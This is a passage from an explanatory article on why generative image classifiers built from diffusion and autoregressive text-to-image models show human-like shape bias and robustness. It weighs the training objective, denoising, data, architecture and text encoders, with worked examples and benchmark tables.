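# Why generative image classifiers look robust: training objective, noise, data, architecture and text

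## How a generative model classifies images, and the results to be explained

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as dog, chair or airplane. Since 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet made deep learning the standard method, researchers have mostly built discriminative classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to predict the label directly from the image. Such a classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x. A generative classifier instead models p(x|y), the probability of image x given label y, and picks the label under which the image is most probable.

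Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trace generative classification back to Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936. The approach fell out of favour in the deep learning era, partly because nobody had a good enough model of what photographs look like. The text-to-image generators of 2022, such as Imagen and Stable Diffusion, were good enough to produce realistic pictures from a written prompt, and within a year researchers had turned them into classifiers without further training. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, then reported that these classifiers, like people but unlike most neural networks, identify objects by shape rather than surface texture. Two of the three generators they tested also came close to human accuracy on sketches, silhouettes and other images unlike ordinary photographs.

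Researchers disagree about why this happens. Learning to model whole images may be the cause, but the generators were also trained on noisy images and vast amounts of web data, have their own architectures, and use a language network to process prompts. Any of these could produce the same behaviour. The answer matters to vision science as well as engineering because Helmholtz proposed more than 150 years ago that the brain infers the likely causes of sensory input, which would require a generative model of the world.

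### From a model of images to a label

Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x)

The denominator p(x) is the same for every label, so it cannot affect which label wins. The term p(y), called the prior, is the probability of a label before anyone has looked at the image. With K candidate labels and no reason to favour any of them, each has a prior of 1/K, and the prior drops out as well. What remains is the generative decision rule:

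predicted label = the y with the highest p(x|y), or equivalently the highest log p(x|y)

Taking the logarithm keeps the labels in the same order and turns long products into sums. Assuming a uniform prior is harmless in the experiments below because each category has the same number of test images.

A text-to-image generator takes a sentence rather than a label, so Jaini and colleagues put every label into the template "A bad photo of a …" and compared log p(x|y) across the sentences. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the generator was never trained to classify.

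### The diffusion classifier

Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, networks that learn to generate images by learning to remove noise from them. In training, the network receives an image with random noise added, together with its caption, and has to estimate the noise or, equivalently, the clean image. In 2023, two groups independently found a way to classify images with such a network: Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, and Clark and Jaini, in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*. The procedure for a single image x is as follows.

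1. Draw a noise level t and a field of Gaussian noise ε, and mix the noise into the image: x_t = αx + σε. At low noise levels α is close to 1 and σ close to 0; at high noise levels it is the other way round.
2. Run the network on x_t once per candidate label, each time with that label's prompt, to get an estimate ε̂ of the noise.
3. Record the squared error ‖ε − ε̂‖² for each label.
4. Repeat with new draws of t and ε, and average the errors for each label.
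5. Output the label with the lowest average error.

A correct caption should help the network remove noise from an image. For example, the network should denoise a noisy photograph of a Great Pyrenees slightly better when its prompt contains "Great Pyrenees" than when it contains "Samoyed".

The mathematical justification is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. A diffusion model cannot compute log p(x|y) exactly, because that would mean integrating over every sequence of noisy images that could end in x. It can compute a lower bound. Apart from one small term that Li and colleagues neglect, the bound is a weighted average of denoising errors with a minus sign in front, plus a constant C that does not depend on the label:

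log p(x|y) ≥ ELBO ≈ −E[ w_t ‖ε − ε̂(x_t, y)‖² ] + C

Here E is the average over noise levels and noise draws, and w_t is the weight of noise level t. A lower error means a higher bound, so step 5 takes the minimum.

In practice the rule departs from the theory in two ways. It compares bounds rather than the probabilities themselves, and a bound may be closer to the true value for one label than for another. It also uses different weights from those in the theory. Li and colleagues set every w_t to 1, as in the training of Stable Diffusion, and found that other choices lowered accuracy, but Clark and Jaini found that a different weighting raised it.

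The disagreement is easier to follow with one line of algebra. Clark and Jaini measure the error of the reconstructed image x̂ instead of the error of the estimated noise. Since x = (x_t − σε)/α, the two errors differ only by a factor:

‖ε − ε̂‖² = (α²/σ²) ‖x − x̂‖²

The factor α²/σ², the signal-to-noise ratio, becomes very large when there is little noise. Counting all noise errors equally therefore counts image errors very heavily at the lowest noise levels, where Imagen classifies poorly. Clark and Jaini replaced the factor with exp(−7t), where t runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. They chose this curve because it looked like the weights they had fitted on CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled photographs. On Caltech101, another set of object photographs, a hand-made weighting of this form raised Imagen's accuracy from 56.1% to 68.9% and Stable Diffusion's from 71.4% to 73.0%.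 Jaini and colleagues kept exp(−7t), so all their results for diffusion models depend on a manual choice of how much each noise level counts.

Some noise levels are more informative than others. When Li and colleagues classified cat and dog breeds using a single noise level at a time, accuracy peaked at about step 500 of 1,000. This makes sense because with very little noise the picture is still clear and the prompt adds almost nothing, while with very heavy noise hardly any of the picture is left. Even so, spreading the draws evenly over the whole range worked best as the number of draws grew.

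The method is slow. The error varies far more with the random noise than with the prompt, so both groups test all labels on the same noisy images and look only at the differences in error. Clark and Jaini estimate that this cuts the number of samples about a hundredfold, and that discarding hopeless labels early gives another eight- to tenfold reduction. Even so, Li and colleagues needed 18 seconds on one graphics card to classify a pet photograph, and about 1,000 seconds for an image from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, which has 1,000 categories. Nobody proposes these classifiers for everyday use, but they are useful for studying the generators.

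### The autoregressive classifier

An autoregressive classifier adds no noise and needs no bound. It scores an image much as a language model scores a sentence, one piece at a time. A separate network, the tokenizer, first converts the image into a sequence of discrete tokens by matching each patch to the nearest entry in a learned codebook. In Parti, the generator that Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, built at Google, an image of 256 × 256 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens, each one of 8,192 possible types. The main network predicts every token from the prompt and the tokens before it. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole sequence is the product of these predictions, so its logarithm is a sum:

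log p(x|y) = log p(x₁|y) + log p(x₂|x₁, y) + … + log p(x_N|x₁, …, x_{N−1}, y)

Suppose an image has only three tokens. If the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 with the prompt "dog", and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05 with the prompt "cat", the products are 0.010 and 0.004, so the model classifies the image as a dog.

One pass through the network per label gives every term of the sum. Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026) point out in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* that a diffusion classifier typically needs 100 to 250 passes to do the same. The result is also exact rather than a bound, but only for the tokens, which are a compressed copy of the picture. Parti matters to the dispute because it models whole images without denoising.

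### What the benchmarks measure

Shape bias goes back to Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to make images in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. There are 1,280 of these cue-conflict images, 80 for each of 16 everyday categories. A person or a network has to name one category, and the score compares two kinds of answer:

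shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

A network that names the shape on 300 images, the texture on 100 and something else on the other 880 has a shape bias of 75%. People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, scored 22.1%.

Shape bias excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, so a model can have a high shape bias and still make many mistakes. Clark and Jaini reported a stricter figure for the same dataset, the share of all images that a model classifies by shape. It was 84.4% for Imagen, 72.5% for Stable Diffusion and 51.6% for CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions.

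Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share of correct answers on images that differ systematically from the training images. It shows how often a classifier fails but not whether it fails on the same pictures as people do. For that purpose Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency. Suppose two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on a share of the images equal to

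c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency compares the agreement actually observed, c_obs, with this chance level. It is the statistic known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Two observers who are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of the images by chance. Their κ is 0 if they agree on 82% and 0.5 if they agree on 91%. A negative κ means that they tend to fail on different images. Observers that use the same strategy should have a high κ, but a high κ does not prove that they do.

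Effective robustness, which Jaini and colleagues did not report but much of the later work relies on, corrects for the fact that better classifiers usually do better everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on a shifted test, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The model that started at 90% still wins on the shifted images, yet it lost far more ground. Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β through the results of 78 standard ImageNet models, which predicts accuracy on the shifted test from accuracy on the standard one. The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above that curve:

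ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_standard(f))

Li and colleagues tested a diffusion classifier trained only on ImageNet. It scored 77.3% on ordinary ImageNet images and 19.6% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that another network had misclassified. A discriminative vision transformer scored 78.0% and 5.2% on the same two sets.

When a dataset contains a misleading correlation, researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup a classifier handles worst. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, very few of the blond people are men. A classifier can therefore do well on average by treating "man" as a sign of "not blond", but this shortcut shows up as low accuracy on blond men.

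### The results of 2023

Jaini and colleagues tested Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti on the benchmark from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). The benchmark has 17 datasets. Five each contain one type of altered image: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images, or photographs repainted in the style of paintings. The other twelve degrade photographs in graded steps, for instance with increasing blur or noise. For the human data, 90 observers completed 85,120 trials in a darkened laboratory. In each trial, an observer saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then a patterned mask that cut short further visual processing, and then chose among 16 categories. "Human-level" on this benchmark therefore means the level people reach after seeing each image only briefly.

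For comparison there were 52 discriminative models from the benchmark, along with CLIP and three versions of ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. These are the main results:

| System | Type | Shape bias | OOD accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | diffusion classifier | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | diffusion classifier | 93% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
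| Parti | autoregressive classifier | 92% | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | image–caption matching | 57% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | discriminative | 87% | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| ViT-L, 14 million images | discriminative | 42% | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 | discriminative | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |

The generators had a clearly higher shape bias than the discriminative models. Individual people ranged from 92% to 99%, with an average of 96%. All three generators fell within that range, and no discriminative model did.

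On accuracy, ViT-22B beat every generative model with 0.80, and a version fine-tuned on smaller images reached 0.84. Imagen came sixth and Stable Diffusion tenth among all the models in the published ranking, which is impressive for systems that were never trained as classifiers. Parti's shape bias is more than four times that of ResNet-50, but its accuracy is only slightly higher, at 0.58 against 0.56. Whatever gives a classifier a human-like shape bias evidently does not guarantee that it classifies unfamiliar images accurately, so the two findings may well need separate explanations.

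Imagen is the only generative classifier with an advantage in error consistency. Stable Diffusion ties with ViT-22B, and CLIP with 80 prompts does better than both Stable Diffusion and Parti. Imagen's consistency with people is still well below the consistency between people.

Some failures are also not visible in the averages. All three generators were considerably worse than people at recognising rotated objects, and they also had trouble drawing them on request. Imagen did badly on high-pass filtered images, which keep fine detail but lose the broad pattern of light and dark. Jaini and colleagues suspect that the exp(−7t) weighting is the cause. The CLIP figures depend on the wording of the prompts. CLIP's shape bias was 80% with one prompt and 57% with eighty, although *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found hardly any difference between three ways of prompting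 CLIP models.

The accuracy column also calls for caution because Geirhos and colleagues designed the 17 datasets to test networks trained on ImageNet. Those networks were trained almost entirely on photographs, so sketches are new to them, but a generator trained on hundreds of millions of web images may have had many similar sketches in its training data. Li and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the test images resemble anything in such models' training data. *LAION-C* (2025) is a newer benchmark for models trained at web scale, with new data from 19 people who could look at each distorted image for 2.5 seconds.

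### What differed between the compared systems

As Jaini and colleagues point out, all three generators are smaller than ViT-22B and trained on less data, so neither size nor the amount of data can explain their higher shape bias. Many other differences could, because the systems differ in nearly every respect. The table below draws on the model descriptions in Clark and Jaini, Yu and colleagues, and *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023).

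| System | Training objective | Gaussian noise in training | Training data | Parameters | Input size (pixels) | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | denoise an image, given its caption | yes, on pixels | about 860 million captioned images | 2 billion | 64 × 64 | T5, trained on text alone |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | denoise a compressed image, given its caption | yes, on the compressed image | subsets of LAION-5B, a web collection | 890 million | 512 × 512 | taken from CLIP |
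| Parti | predict the next image token, given the caption | no | captioned images | 3 billion | 256 × 256 | pretrained on text and captioned images |
| CLIP | match images with captions | no | 400 million captioned images | about 400 million | 224 × 224 | trained together with the image network |
| ViT-22B | predict labels | no | about 4 billion labelled images | 22 billion | 224 × 224, then 384 × 384 | none |
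| ResNet-50 | predict labels | no | about 1 million labelled images | about 25 million | 224 × 224 | none |

Any two rows of the table differ in more than one column. Comparing Imagen with Parti does not isolate the effect of noise, because they also differ in resolution, text encoder and the form in which the network receives the image. Stable Diffusion and CLIP share a text encoder, which suggests that the encoder alone does not produce the gap between them, but their objectives, training images and resolutions all differ. The text encoder is still an important component. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the paper that introduced Imagen, reported that enlarging the text encoder improved the pictures and their match to the prompt much more than enlarging the image network did.

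Clark and Jaini warned that their comparison with CLIP was not direct, and that training models of the same size on the same data would be very expensive. Two years later, Li, Kumar and Pathak still thought the shape bias might come from the extra training data or from diffusion itself, rather than from generative modelling. Jaini and colleagues favoured denoising as the explanation, based on a side experiment with a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. But they listed the different language encoders as a possible confound and conceded that "any differences between the models cannot currently be attributed to a single factor".

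## The case that modelling the whole image gives robustness

Of the possible causes, the training objective has the most developed theory. Li, Kumar and Pathak argue that a model of p(x|y) works better on unfamiliar images because it has to learn everything in the picture, while a model of p(y|x) only has to learn something that predicts the label.

Their argument is about shortcuts, or spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. A core feature predicts it everywhere. In Waterbirds, a benchmark that pastes birds onto landscapes, a classifier has to tell water birds from land birds. The bird is the core feature and the background is a spurious one, because most of the water birds in the training data appear in front of water. Images on which the shortcut gives the right answer form the majority group, and those on which it fails, such as a duck in a forest,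 form the minority group.

### Why a shortcut can end the learning

A network learns by following gradients. For each training example, the gradient gives the direction in which to change the parameters and how strongly the example pushes that way. A discriminative classifier usually minimises −log p(y|x), where y is the correct label. With two labels, the gradient of this loss contains the factor

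1 − p(y|x)

When the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, the factor is 0.5. When that probability reaches 0.99, the factor falls to 0.01, and the example has only a fiftieth as much effect on the weight update.

A network that uses only the background can become this confident on the whole majority group. From then on it learns almost nothing from those images, even though they all show a bird too. The minority images still produce large gradients, but there are so few of them that a large network can memorise them one by one without learning what a water bird looks like.

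A generative classifier minimises −log p(x|y) instead. The label and the background do not determine the bird's pixels, so a model that models birds badly has a high loss on every image, in both the majority and minority groups. To reduce that loss, it has to learn about birds as well as backgrounds.

Learning a feature does not yet mean relying on it. Suppose, for simplicity, that bird and background are independent once the label is known. The generative score then splits into two terms:

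log [p(x|water) / p(x|land)] = log [p(bird|water) / p(bird|land)] + log [p / p]

If a lake is nine times as common behind water birds as behind land birds, it adds log 9 ≈ 2.2 to the score. If webbed feet are a thousand times as common on water birds as on land birds, they add log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 and outweigh the lake. Li, Kumar and Pathak therefore expect generative classifiers to favour the features that agree with the label most consistently.

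A perfect discriminative classifier would weigh the bird and the background just as a perfect generative one would, since Bayes' rule turns the true p(x|y) into the true p(y|x). The dispute is therefore about what imperfect models learn from limited data, and only experiments or worked examples with such data can settle it.

### The gradient measurement

Li, Kumar and Pathak measured gradients during training to check whether the learning signal disappears. They used text rather than images, taken from CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The minority group was toxic comments about Black people. They compared a discriminative transformer with an autoregressive classifier, a small language model that receives the label as its first token.

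For each comment they computed the length of the gradient vector, then averaged these lengths within each group. They divided every value by the same model's majority-group average at epoch 5, because the two models have different losses (an epoch is one pass through the training data). In the discriminative model, the majority gradient quickly fell to almost nothing, while the minority gradient started high but eventually decayed too. In the generative model, the two groups had very similar gradients throughout, which grew slightly during training.

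The discriminative half of this result fits the theory well, but the generative half is weaker evidence because a large gradient does not show what the model is learning. Li, Kumar and Pathak note that a generative model can always make any single example more probable, so its per-example gradients never reach zero. They can still be large at the end of training, when they cancel out across examples and the model has stopped improving. Some of the signal presumably also concerns wording unrelated to toxicity.

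### A worked example without images

The cleanest support comes from an artificial problem with no diffusion, no web data, no text encoder and no neural network. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has three kinds of features:

- a core feature, drawn from a Gaussian with mean y and standard deviation σ = 0.15;
- a spurious feature, equal to yB with probability 0.9 and to −yB with probability 0.1, where B sets its scale;
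- 1,024 noise features, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.36 whatever the label.

The noise features are part of the data, like irrelevant detail in a photograph, and are unrelated to the noise that diffusion models learn to remove. The core feature alone is enough for perfect classification, because each of its two class means lies more than six standard deviations from the midpoint between them.

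Li, Kumar and Pathak compared two linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and predict the sign of the sum. The generative one is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a descendant of Fisher's method of 1936. It models each class as a Gaussian cloud with its own mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ that both classes share. Bayes' rule then gives the weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

With unlimited data, each feature's weight is the difference between its two class means divided by its variance within a class, because the features are independent given the label.

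For the core feature, the means are +1 and −1 and the variance is σ², so the weight is 2/σ² ≈ 88.9. For the spurious feature, the means are +0.8B and −0.8B and the variance is B² − (0.8B)² = 0.36B², so the weight is 1.6B / 0.36B² ≈ 4.4/B. The noise features have the same mean in both classes, so their weight is zero.

Division by the variance is what makes LDA favour low-variance features. The spurious feature has the value B or −B, so it moves the score by 4.4 in one direction or the other, whatever its scale. A minority example with y = +1 has the score

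88.9 · x_core − 4.4

which is positive whenever x_core is above 0.05. Since x_core averages 1 and rarely strays far from it, LDA gets practically every minority example right.

The discriminative classifier is logistic regression, which fits p(y|x) directly. When a linear rule can separate the training examples perfectly, gradient descent drives unregularised logistic regression towards the max-margin solution. Up to scale, this is the smallest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

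That criterion favours shortcuts. Putting some weight on the spurious feature raises the scores of 90% of the examples at once, so the core feature needs less. The noise features can be used to fit the other 10%. The noise part of a single example is a vector of length √(1,024 × 0.36) ≈ 19, almost perpendicular to that of any other example, so a weight vector of length 1/19 in its direction raises that one example's score by a full point. Memorising a few dozen examples this way takes very little weight, but when there are several hundred exceptions to memorise, relying on the core feature takes less.

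The simulations, averaged over 25 random repetitions, support this. The two methods had about the same in-distribution accuracy, but LDA was much more accurate on the minority group and had essentially no accuracy gap between the groups. LDA put almost no weight on the spurious feature after as few as 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression kept a substantial weight on it until trained on thousands.

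By the formula above, LDA gives the spurious feature a small but nonzero weight, although Li, Kumar and Pathak conclude from the absence of a gap that LDA does not use it at all. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) proves that, in a similar problem with two features, Fisher's discriminant keeps using the spurious feature as long as that feature agrees with the label more often than not. LDA's protection against the spurious feature is therefore partial, and depends on how reliable the core feature is.

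### When the result reverses

Li, Kumar and Pathak then raised σ from 0.15 to 0.6 and left everything else alone. LDA now did consistently worse than logistic regression, both in-distribution and on the minority group. They suspect that the variance of the core feature is the decisive factor, and the formula for the weights agrees:

| LDA with unlimited data | σ = 0.15 | σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the core feature | 88.9 | 5.6 |
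| Effect of the spurious feature on the score | ±4.4 | ±4.4 |
| Core value that a minority example with y = +1 needs | above 0.05 | above 0.8 |
| Accuracy on the majority group | about 100% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy on the minority group | about 100% | 63% |

At σ = 0.6, the core feature alone would give 95% accuracy on both groups, so giving more weight to consistent features now makes LDA rely more on the shortcut.

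LDA also wrongly treats the spurious feature as Gaussian, although it has only two possible values. A feature that is right nine times out of ten should contribute log 9 ≈ 2.2 to the log-odds, but LDA gives it twice that. Logistic regression makes no assumption about how the features are distributed, and with unlimited data it would find the correct weights and classify 84% of the minority group correctly. At σ = 0.15, LDA's mistake does no harm because the core feature outweighs the spurious one twentyfold.

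Li, Kumar and Pathak mapped these regimes more fully in what they call a phase diagram. They trained LDA and logistic regression on 32 examples at a time, varying the scale of the spurious feature and the variance of the noise features. LDA is more accurate both in and out of distribution when the noise features vary a lot, because logistic regression then overfits to them. Logistic regression is more accurate in both settings when they vary little. When the noise is moderate and the spurious feature is strong enough, logistic regression is better in-distribution and LDA is better out of distribution, while the reverse hardly ever occurs.

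They also assign real benchmarks to these phases, for instance placing Waterbirds in the region where the generative method wins on both counts. They base these assignments on which classifier won rather than on measured features of the data, and they acknowledge that B and the noise variance are hard to determine from a real dataset. The diagram therefore shows that both outcomes are possible, but it cannot yet be used to predict which will occur on a new collection of photographs.

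### Does the example generalise to neural networks?

LDA computes its weights from a formula instead of by gradient descent, so the example cannot test the claim that discriminative networks stop learning too early. It tests only the preference for consistent features, and only in linear models.

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, object that comparing LDA with logistic regression does not isolate the effect of the objective. The two methods also compute their weights differently, and LDA's formula assumes Gaussian data, which gives it an advantage when the data are mostly Gaussian. This criticism is fair at σ = 0.15.

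They therefore repeated the experiment with two small neural networks on almost the same artificial data, again with a spurious feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The discriminative network had 17,410 parameters and the generative one, called MADE, had 18,440. MADE predicted each feature from the label and the features before it. Both networks had the same depth, width and training procedure. The discriminative network had higher overall and worst-group accuracy at every amount of training data, and a pair of transformers showed the same pattern.

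Part of the disagreement may come from the data. The main version of this experiment has two noise features rather than 1,024, which gives a discriminative model little to memorise with, and logistic regression also does better in the phase diagrams when there is little noise. But Kasa and colleagues also tried up to 64 noise features, and the generative network fell to nearly random guessing while the discriminative one lost very little. This is the opposite of the linear example, where more noise helps the generative model.

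A likely reason is that MADE has to learn from training that the noise features look the same under both labels. Small errors in this add to the score and accumulate over many features. Having to model everything forces a classifier to learn the core feature, but it also lets mistakes about everything else affect the classification. Which effect is larger depends on how good the generative model is, and modern image generators are very good. Still, the experiment shows that a generative objective does not always protect against shortcuts.

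*Chroma-VAE* (Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) had earlier reached a similar conclusion about variational autoencoders, generative models that compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it. Training pushes these models to represent the whole image, but Yang and colleagues found that this alone did not prevent shortcut learning. They also found that shortcuts take up very little of the code, so they proposed isolating the shortcut in a small part of it and training a second classifier on the rest.

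### Results on real images

For real images, Li, Kumar and Pathak trained a new diffusion model on each of four benchmarks, with class labels instead of text prompts, and used it as a diffusion classifier. The benchmarks were Waterbirds, CelebA, Camelyon17 and FMoW. Camelyon17 contains tissue images, with three hospitals' images used for training and another's for testing. FMoW contains satellite images, and its test images come from a later period than its training images.

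The discriminative baselines were ResNets, also trained from scratch. Some were trained in the standard way, and others with methods for resisting unknown shortcuts, such as training a second network with extra copies of the examples the first one got wrong. The table gives accuracies in per cent. "Shifted" means OOD accuracy for Camelyon17, worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and CelebA, and worst-region accuracy on later images for FMoW.

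| Benchmark | In-distribution: standard ResNet | In-distribution: diffusion | Shifted: standard ResNet | Shifted: best discriminative method | Shifted: diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |

The diffusion classifier has the highest shifted accuracy on all four, although it was tuned less than the ResNets. Li, Kumar and Pathak tried three sizes of ResNet with four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay, but ran the diffusion models with the default settings for image generation. They chose all models by accuracy on in-distribution validation images, without using any knowledge of the shortcut.

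The size of the advantage varies widely. On CelebA, the ResNet came within half a point of the diffusion classifier when blond and non-blond people appeared equally often during training. On Waterbirds the gap is very large, but the diffusion classifier is also eight points more accurate in-distribution. When Li, Kumar and Pathak plotted shifted against in-distribution accuracy, both kinds of model lay on the same trend line for Waterbirds and FMoW. The Waterbirds gap, the most striking result in the table, is therefore not evidence of effective robustness, which is the extra OOD accuracy that in-distribution accuracy cannot explain.

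Of the four image benchmarks, only CelebA clearly showed effective robustness. Camelyon17 may show it too, but its results are noisy. Two further image benchmarks, Living-17 and Entity-30, also showed it, and the effect was much stronger on Entity-30. For those two, the discriminative results came from an earlier publication and included networks with stronger augmentation and adversarial training.

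Training from scratch makes the comparison fairer but also weakens the discriminative classifier. Researchers usually start from a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, as *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) does. Li, Kumar and Pathak tested a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, but only on CelebA. It did better than the one trained from scratch, but its effective robustness was still well below the diffusion classifier's. The same test on Waterbirds would have been more informative, because the gap between the two kinds of classifier is largest there.

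Li, Kumar and Pathak generated pictures from the same starting noise at several points in the CelebA model's training. The last picture showed a blond man, a combination that is rare in the data. They take this as a sign that the model had come to tie hair colour less closely to gender. Accuracy also rose as the model got better at removing noise from held-out images. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell when the model began to overfit and its denoising got worse. Better classification therefore goes with better modelling of the images, although a close link is to be expected when the classifier works by comparing denoising errors.

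Diffusion classifiers can also depend heavily on the background. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) tested pretrained text-to-image models as zero-shot classifiers on ImageNet-B, a benchmark with altered backgrounds, and found that their accuracy dropped much more than that of an open version of CLIP. This is compatible with the theory, because a model of the whole image also models the background, which often covers more pixels than the object, and the denoising error gives the object no extra weight. Whether the background outweighs the object depends on how closely the background is tied to the prompt in the training data.

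### What differed besides the objective

The generative and discriminative image classifiers also had different architectures and inputs. The diffusion model was a 395-million-parameter U-Net, a network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again. The standard ResNet-50 has 26 million parameters. Larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds, so size alone is unlikely to explain the difference in robustness, but a U-Net also differs from a ResNet in other ways. Sudakov and colleagues later compared generative and discriminative transformers of similar size on ImageNet.

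The difference in inputs matters more for the dispute about texture. The ResNets received pixels, while the U-Net received latents, which are images compressed by an autoencoder. The autoencoder turns 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each into a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers at each position, a 48-fold reduction in the number of values.

Li, Kumar and Pathak took this autoencoder from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the work that led to Stable Diffusion. Its autoencoders were trained on OpenImages, a large public collection of photographs. Hugging Face's *Improved Autoencoders* confirms this for the version with the same compression, and describes later versions that were trained further on web images from LAION. Part of the autoencoder's training loss also compared images using the features of another pretrained network. The diffusion model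 was trained from scratch, but on a representation that already reflected a great deal of outside data.

Li, Kumar and Pathak noticed this problem and replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis (PCA), which they fitted separately to each benchmark. They cut every image into patches of 8 × 8 pixels and described each patch by the four numbers that capture most of the variation between patches. The full results are as follows:

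| Shifted accuracy (%) | Pretrained autoencoder | PCA fitted to the benchmark | Standard ResNet on pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4 | 61.7 | 32.2 |
| CelebA | 69.4 | 71.1 | 50.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 90.8 | 93.8 | 78.3 |

They conclude that the pretrained autoencoder has no consistent effect. That is true across the three benchmarks, and the diffusion classifier beats the standard ResNet without any outside data. On Waterbirds, however, its advantage shrinks by more than a third without the autoencoder.

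PCA removes the outside data but still compresses each patch, from 192 numbers to four. In photographs, the leading components mostly describe average colour and gradual changes in brightness. The autoencoder also discards fine detail that people barely notice. In both versions, the diffusion model was therefore trained without much of the fine texture available to the ResNets. The comparison does not include a ResNet trained on the same latents, which would have shown how much this matters.

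Every generative image classifier in these experiments learned by removing Gaussian noise, while the ResNets trained without noise. Li, Kumar and Pathak changed the objective while keeping the network the same, but only for text. The robustness in their image results could therefore equally well come from modelling the whole image or from training with noise.

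## The case that denoising gives robustness by hiding fine texture

A diffusion classifier adds Gaussian noise to an image before it compares the labels, and the noise destroys fine detail sooner than broad structure. Textures such as fur, bark and elephant skin consist largely of fine detail, so a classifier that only works with noisy images may have to rely on shape.

Both 2023 papers that reported Imagen's results on cue-conflict images favoured this explanation. Clark and Jaini believed denoising was critical, and compared it to earlier work that used a diffusion model to clean up adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier. Jaini and colleagues noticed that the images their diffusion models reconstructed during classification had usually lost their texture. They suggested that denoising makes these models rely more on an image's broad structure, and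 so on the object's shape.

### Why noise hides fine detail first

Fourier analysis describes an image as a sum of wave patterns of light and dark. A pattern's frequency, f, is the number of cycles that fit across the image, so low frequencies carry the broad layout and high frequencies carry the fine detail. A pattern's power is its squared strength. *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation* (Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin, 2022) reports that power in photographs falls roughly as 1/f², so a pattern twice as fine has about a quarter of the power.

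Unlike natural images, the white noise used in standard diffusion models has the same average power at all frequencies, because it is independent at every pixel. Randono (2025), in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, argues from this mismatch that natural images are closer to noise that emphasises large scales.

Let the image have power A/f² and the noise power N. Mixing them as x_t = αx + σε multiplies the first by α² and the second by σ², so the signal-to-noise ratio at frequency f is

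SNR(f) = α²A / (σ²N f²)

The ratio equals 1 at the cut-off frequency

f_c = (α/σ) · √(A/N)

The image is stronger than the noise below the cut-off frequency f_c and weaker above it. A and N are the same at every noise level, so f_c is proportional to α/σ.

Many diffusion models keep α² + σ² = 1. At α² = 0.5, image and noise have equal weight and α/σ is 1. At α² = 0.1, α/σ is √(0.1/0.9) = 1/3, so the cut-off falls to a third of its earlier value, for example from 30 cycles to 10 in a photograph. Thirty cycles is close to the finest pattern that Imagen's 64-pixel input can hold. With a cut-off of ten cycles, little more than an animal's outline and larger parts would remain.

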